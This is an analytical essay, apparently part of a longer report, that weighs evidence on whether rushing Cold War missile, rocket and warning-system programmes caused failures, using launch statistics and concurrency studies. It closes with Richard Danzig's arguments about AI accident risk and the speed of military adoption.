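The Aerospace Corporation (2019) studied more than 800 American and European launches and found that experience with a rocket family was among the most important influences on reliability. New engines matter too. An example in the FAA's draft guide, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, groups the first two flights of new operators' rockets by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. In the riskiest group, 10 of 14 flights failed, compared with 9 of 53 in the others.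 The N1 fell in between, because Korolev's bureau had launched Sputnik but its engine supplier had never flown a rocket engine.

Rockets that reuse proven parts do much better. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, looked at the first two flights of new or significantly modified American rockets from experienced developers. Of these 151 flights, 15 failed, or 10%. Many of the rockets were existing models with a change such as a different upper stage.

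*Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) lists the first attempt to reach orbit by each of 48 families of rockets, which allows a rough comparison of hurried and unhurried ones. Of the 48 attempts, 21 failed outright. The United States and the Soviet Union made 16 of them between 1957 and 1969, when they were racing each other, and six failed (38%). Of the other 32, 15 failed (47%), including those of Britain's Black Arrow and Europe's Ariane 5, neither of which was built in a race with a military rival.

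This comparison makes the hurried rockets look more reliable than they were. A reply in The Space Review objected that Day's list mixes all-new rockets with improved versions of older ones. For example, the Atlas that reached orbit on its first attempt in 1958 came after Atlas missiles had already failed in tests. The list is also much too short to show whether haste raised the failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 50%, researchers would need about 170 hurried rockets and as many unhurried ones.

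The FAA's draft guide makes a more direct comparison, though without figures. It reports that rockets built by a "fail fast" method, in which the developer flies early and fixes what breaks, generally fail more often on their first flights than rockets whose developers try to remove weaknesses beforehand. Cross and Vesely also list limited testing of the whole system among the reasons for early failures. Both findings suggest that skipping ground tests does harm, whatever the reason for skipping them.

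Since 2010, new rockets have failed on 45% of first flights, 27% of second, 6% of third and 15% of fourth, according to Seradata. The N1's first crash is therefore almost no evidence about haste, but its four failures in a row are harder to explain by the rocket being new. At those rates, a new rocket would fail all four times only about once in a thousand. The real chance is higher because a bad design tends to keep failing, as SpaceX's Falcon 1 did on its first three flights, and developers often abandon such rockets, which makes later flights look safer than they are. Even so, the N1 did much worse than a typical new rocket.

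### What studies of concurrency found

Researchers have measured concurrency better than any other kind of haste. In a 1988 study, Glass examined 14 American weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached service. He compared each weapon's planned concurrency with the delay in its initial operational capability and with the growth in its unit cost, adjusted for changes in quantity and economic forecasts.

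| Planned concurrency | Programmes | Final unit cost as a share of the first estimate | Delay as a share of planned programme length |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (66% or more) | 4 | 288% | 50% |
| Medium (33–66%) | 5 | 233% | 71% |
| Low (under 33%) | 5 | 193% | 59% |

The more concurrent groups had higher cost growth, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.38, so concurrency accounts for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in cost growth. The high group's average also depends heavily on the Copperhead artillery shell, which cost more than five times its first estimate. Without it, the group's average falls to 208%, below that of the medium group.

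Concurrency had almost no relationship with delay. Glass gives a correlation of 0.12, but the figures in his table produce −0.12, so the more concurrent programmes tended to slip very slightly less. The CH-53 helicopter, whose managers had planned to finish operational testing before production began, had the longest delay relative to its plan.

Fourteen programmes are too few to rule out a strong effect. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with cost runs from about −0.19 to 0.76. The sample also leaves out weapons that never reached service, such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which the Pentagon cancelled in 1985 after buying 146. Managers may also have chosen concurrency for designs they considered easy, which would hide some of the harm concurrency did.

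A larger review, by the Defense Science Board in 1977, found no correlation between concurrency and whether a programme met its goals for cost, schedule and performance. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, looked at 62 programmes from 1940 onwards. Glass could not check the finding because the board did not publish its detailed data or definitions. A check would be useful because the board was recommending a return to concurrency at the time.

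Later RAND studies also suggest that concurrency is not the main cause of the worst overruns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35, Space Programs Drive Air Force Programs’ Cost Growth* reports that RAND found "extreme" cost growth in three space programmes. Cost growth was above average but not extreme for the F-35 fighter, which the Pentagon bought in large numbers before finishing its operational tests.

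*Extreme Cost Growth* (Lorell, Leonard and Doll, 2015) studied six Air Force programmes with especially large cost overruns. It advises planners to consider what earlier systems cost, doubt claims that new technology will be much cheaper, and develop weapons in small steps unless getting them in time clearly matters more than saving money. *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* (Lorell, Payne and Mehta, 2017) compared Air Force programmes and also found small steps promising, but warned that it is hard to decide what each step should contain.

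Auditors have been much more critical of concurrency. In April 2014 GAO told Congress that two missile defence programmes, Ground-based Midcourse Defense and the Navy's SM-3 Block IB interceptor, had produced some equipment before completing tests, which then revealed problems that affected production. It said that some concurrency was understandable, but that committing to production too early often led to extra costs, delays and poor performance.

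The audits and the statistics can both be right. An auditor can trace a repair bill to a decision to build too early, but does not usually know what a slower programme would have cost. A slower programme might have avoided the repairs but spent as much on paying its engineers for several more years. To allow a comparison, Glass proposed that the Pentagon also draw up a plan with as little concurrency as possible for each of its most urgent concurrent projects, and update it as the real programme went along.

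### Telling haste from other causes

The same programmes suffered from novelty, tight budgets, secrecy, poor design and divided management. Each of these would leave somewhat different evidence from haste.

| Other cause | Evidence that would point to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Slower programmes with equally new equipment fail about as often | The N1's first flight |
| Tight budget | Managers had time for a test or component but no money for it | Part of the delay to Thule's tracking radars |
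| Secrecy | Decision-makers lacked facts that others in their government knew | RAND analysts who saw only the Air Force's missile estimates |
| Poor design | The fault returns after engineers have had years to correct it | The N1 engine's oxygen pump, which exploded again in 2014 |
| Divided management | An unhurried programme goes wrong because nobody controls all of it | NORAD's computers |

Secrecy seems to have contributed more to the hurry than to the technical faults. The Americans would have had less reason to rush if they had known how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

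A deadline cannot have caused a failure that happened before it was set. For example, a circuit pin broke in an American interceptor before President Bush ordered the system into service.

How much of the damage came from haste also depends on whether the skipped test would have found the fault. A full ground firing, for example, would have done much more to prevent the N1's first crash than its third.

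Managers' decisions after the pressure eases also help show how much of the damage came from haste. Haste may explain why Korolev rejected a test stand for the N1 rocket in 1964, but not why his successors still had none in 1972, three years after the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon.

Overconfidence is easily mistaken for haste because it makes impossible deadlines seem reasonable. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* blames overconfidence on the American armed forces' "can-do" culture, competition between the services, and managers who exaggerate to win funding. In 1966, for example, the Secretary of the Army said engineers had solved all the major problems of the Nike-X missile defence. Its successor, Safeguard, opened in 1975 and closed within months because of its cost and doubts that it would work against a large attack.

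The same article describes a failure that haste cannot explain. The US Navy spent about fifteen years and $500 million on the rail gun, which uses electricity to fire shells, and cancelled it in 2021. The barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. The Navy lost money, but sailors never had to rely on the gun because it was never fielded.

Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed past launch failures in *Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems Predicated on Human Causal Factors* and found that mistakes in how people worked together were a more common root cause than unreliable parts. People make more of those mistakes when they are rushed, so attributing a failure to human error does not show whether haste contributed to it.

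By these standards, the evidence that haste caused damage is strongest for GMD, whose officials said the faster schedule had made them neglect quality control, and for the R-16 fire, where Marshal Nedelin kept a leaking missile on its pad to meet an anniversary. It is weakest for NORAD's false alarms. In most of the other cases, haste was mixed with other causes, and it makes little sense to give it a percentage of the blame. Korolev, for instance, also lacked the money for a test stand, which more time alone would not have provided.

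### What early fielding bought

Haste gave the United States missiles years earlier than a careful schedule would have. Slower schedules would have delivered the Atlas bases in November 1962 and the first Polaris missile in 1963. The United States would then have faced the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 without either missile in regular service. It would still have had far more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union, and nobody can show that the missiles changed the outcome.

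Unreliable weapons can deter an enemy who doesn't know about their faults. A Soviet planner could not have counted on most of a Polaris submarine's warheads being duds, and half a dozen working ones would still have destroyed several cities. But this deterrence depends on keeping the faults secret, and the government relying on the weapons may not know about the faults either.

Opening Thule early gave the United States radar warning fourteen months sooner than if the Air Force had waited for the site's tracking radar to pass its tests. But the Air Force could have kept most of that benefit and still run the radars on trial for a month first, long enough to discover the problem with the moon.

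Some benefits were unplanned. Spires describes how the Air Force turned its Atlas, Thor and Titan missiles into satellite launchers. Thor, which had been built in a hurry, carried the CORONA satellites, whose photographs helped show that the missile gap, one of the main reasons for hurrying, did not exist. Atlas also launched early infrared satellites designed to detect missile launches.

Using a system also reveals faults that tests miss. Cross and Vesely estimate that a hypothetical new rocket would have a 13% chance of failing on its first flight, but only a 1.3% chance after ten successful flights. This is a good argument for flying early when a failure would destroy only a rocket, but a much weaker one for fielding interceptors early if they then sit unused in silos.

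Waiting also has drawbacks. A slow programme can deliver equipment that is already out of date, and it gives officials more time to change the design or the budget. Glass points out that a tight schedule discourages such changes. War may also come before the equipment is ready. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the US Army had only three of its newest anti-missile Patriots, and it might have had none if the programme had been slower.

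The warning radars are the best example of a programme that suffered because a government waited. Shelving them in 1955 saved money at first but led to the rushed schedule after Sputnik. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake by waiting three years to answer Kennedy's Moon speech, which caused much of the later haste in its own Moon programme.

### Missing evidence

Histories of the arms race tend to focus on disasters, but a list of failures from hurried programmes cannot show whether haste raised the failure rate. If 45% of new rockets failed on their first flight whether or not they were hurried, a writer could still collect 20 famous failures from hurried programmes. Measuring the effect of haste would also require data on hurried successes and unhurried failures, which attract much less attention.

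Lists of successes can be misleading too, because a programme can meet its date and budget and still deliver a weapon with a serious hidden fault. Glass repeats the Defense Science Board's examples of concurrency that worked, including the Polaris submarine and the Minuteman missile. The Navy got Polaris early, but many of its first warheads were duds. One of the early Minuteman warheads needed nuclear tests after deployment to make it safer.

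Secrecy probably keeps more failures than successes out of the public record, because a government that wants its missiles to deter an enemy has reason to publicize a successful launch and hide a faulty warhead. Some near-misses may still be secret.

The record of warning systems has a bigger gap, because no nuclear attack ever tested them. It includes false alarms, but it can't show whether the systems would have missed a real attack. Test launches gave some evidence of what satellites could detect, but a few missiles on a known range are much easier to track than hundreds launched by surprise. A hurried system might have had an undiscovered fault that would have stopped it from detecting an attack in a war.

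The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A full-scale war set off by a false alarm might have left nobody to write its history, so the surviving records come only from a world where every false alarm ended harmlessly. Deterrence is just as hard to measure, because an enemy's decision not to attack usually leaves no public trace.

### Arguments about artificial intelligence

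Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, applied this history to artificial intelligence in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Washington think tank CNAS. He argued that military superiority is not the same as security, because deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents, and because rivals soon acquire the same technology, often with lower safety standards. He wanted the United States to plan for accidents and work with its opponents to reduce them. By July 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he was urging the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, because the first country to use it to repair or attack software would gain a large but temporary advantage. He compared delay to officers' reluctance in the 1990s to vaccinate troops against anthrax until one vaccine could stop every biological threat. The two positions are compatible, since a government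 can move quickly and still prepare for accidents, but he had become more worried about waiting.

There are good objections to comparing these systems with AI. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* treats AI as a different kind of technology from lasers or missile defences. Private companies develop most of it, and so many people use it every day that common faults should appear much sooner than they would in a missile in a silo. But many users may depend on copies of the same model, so one fault could affect all of them at once. The Cold War cases also can't show how likely an AI accident is, because there are too few of them and too many were chosen because something went wrong.
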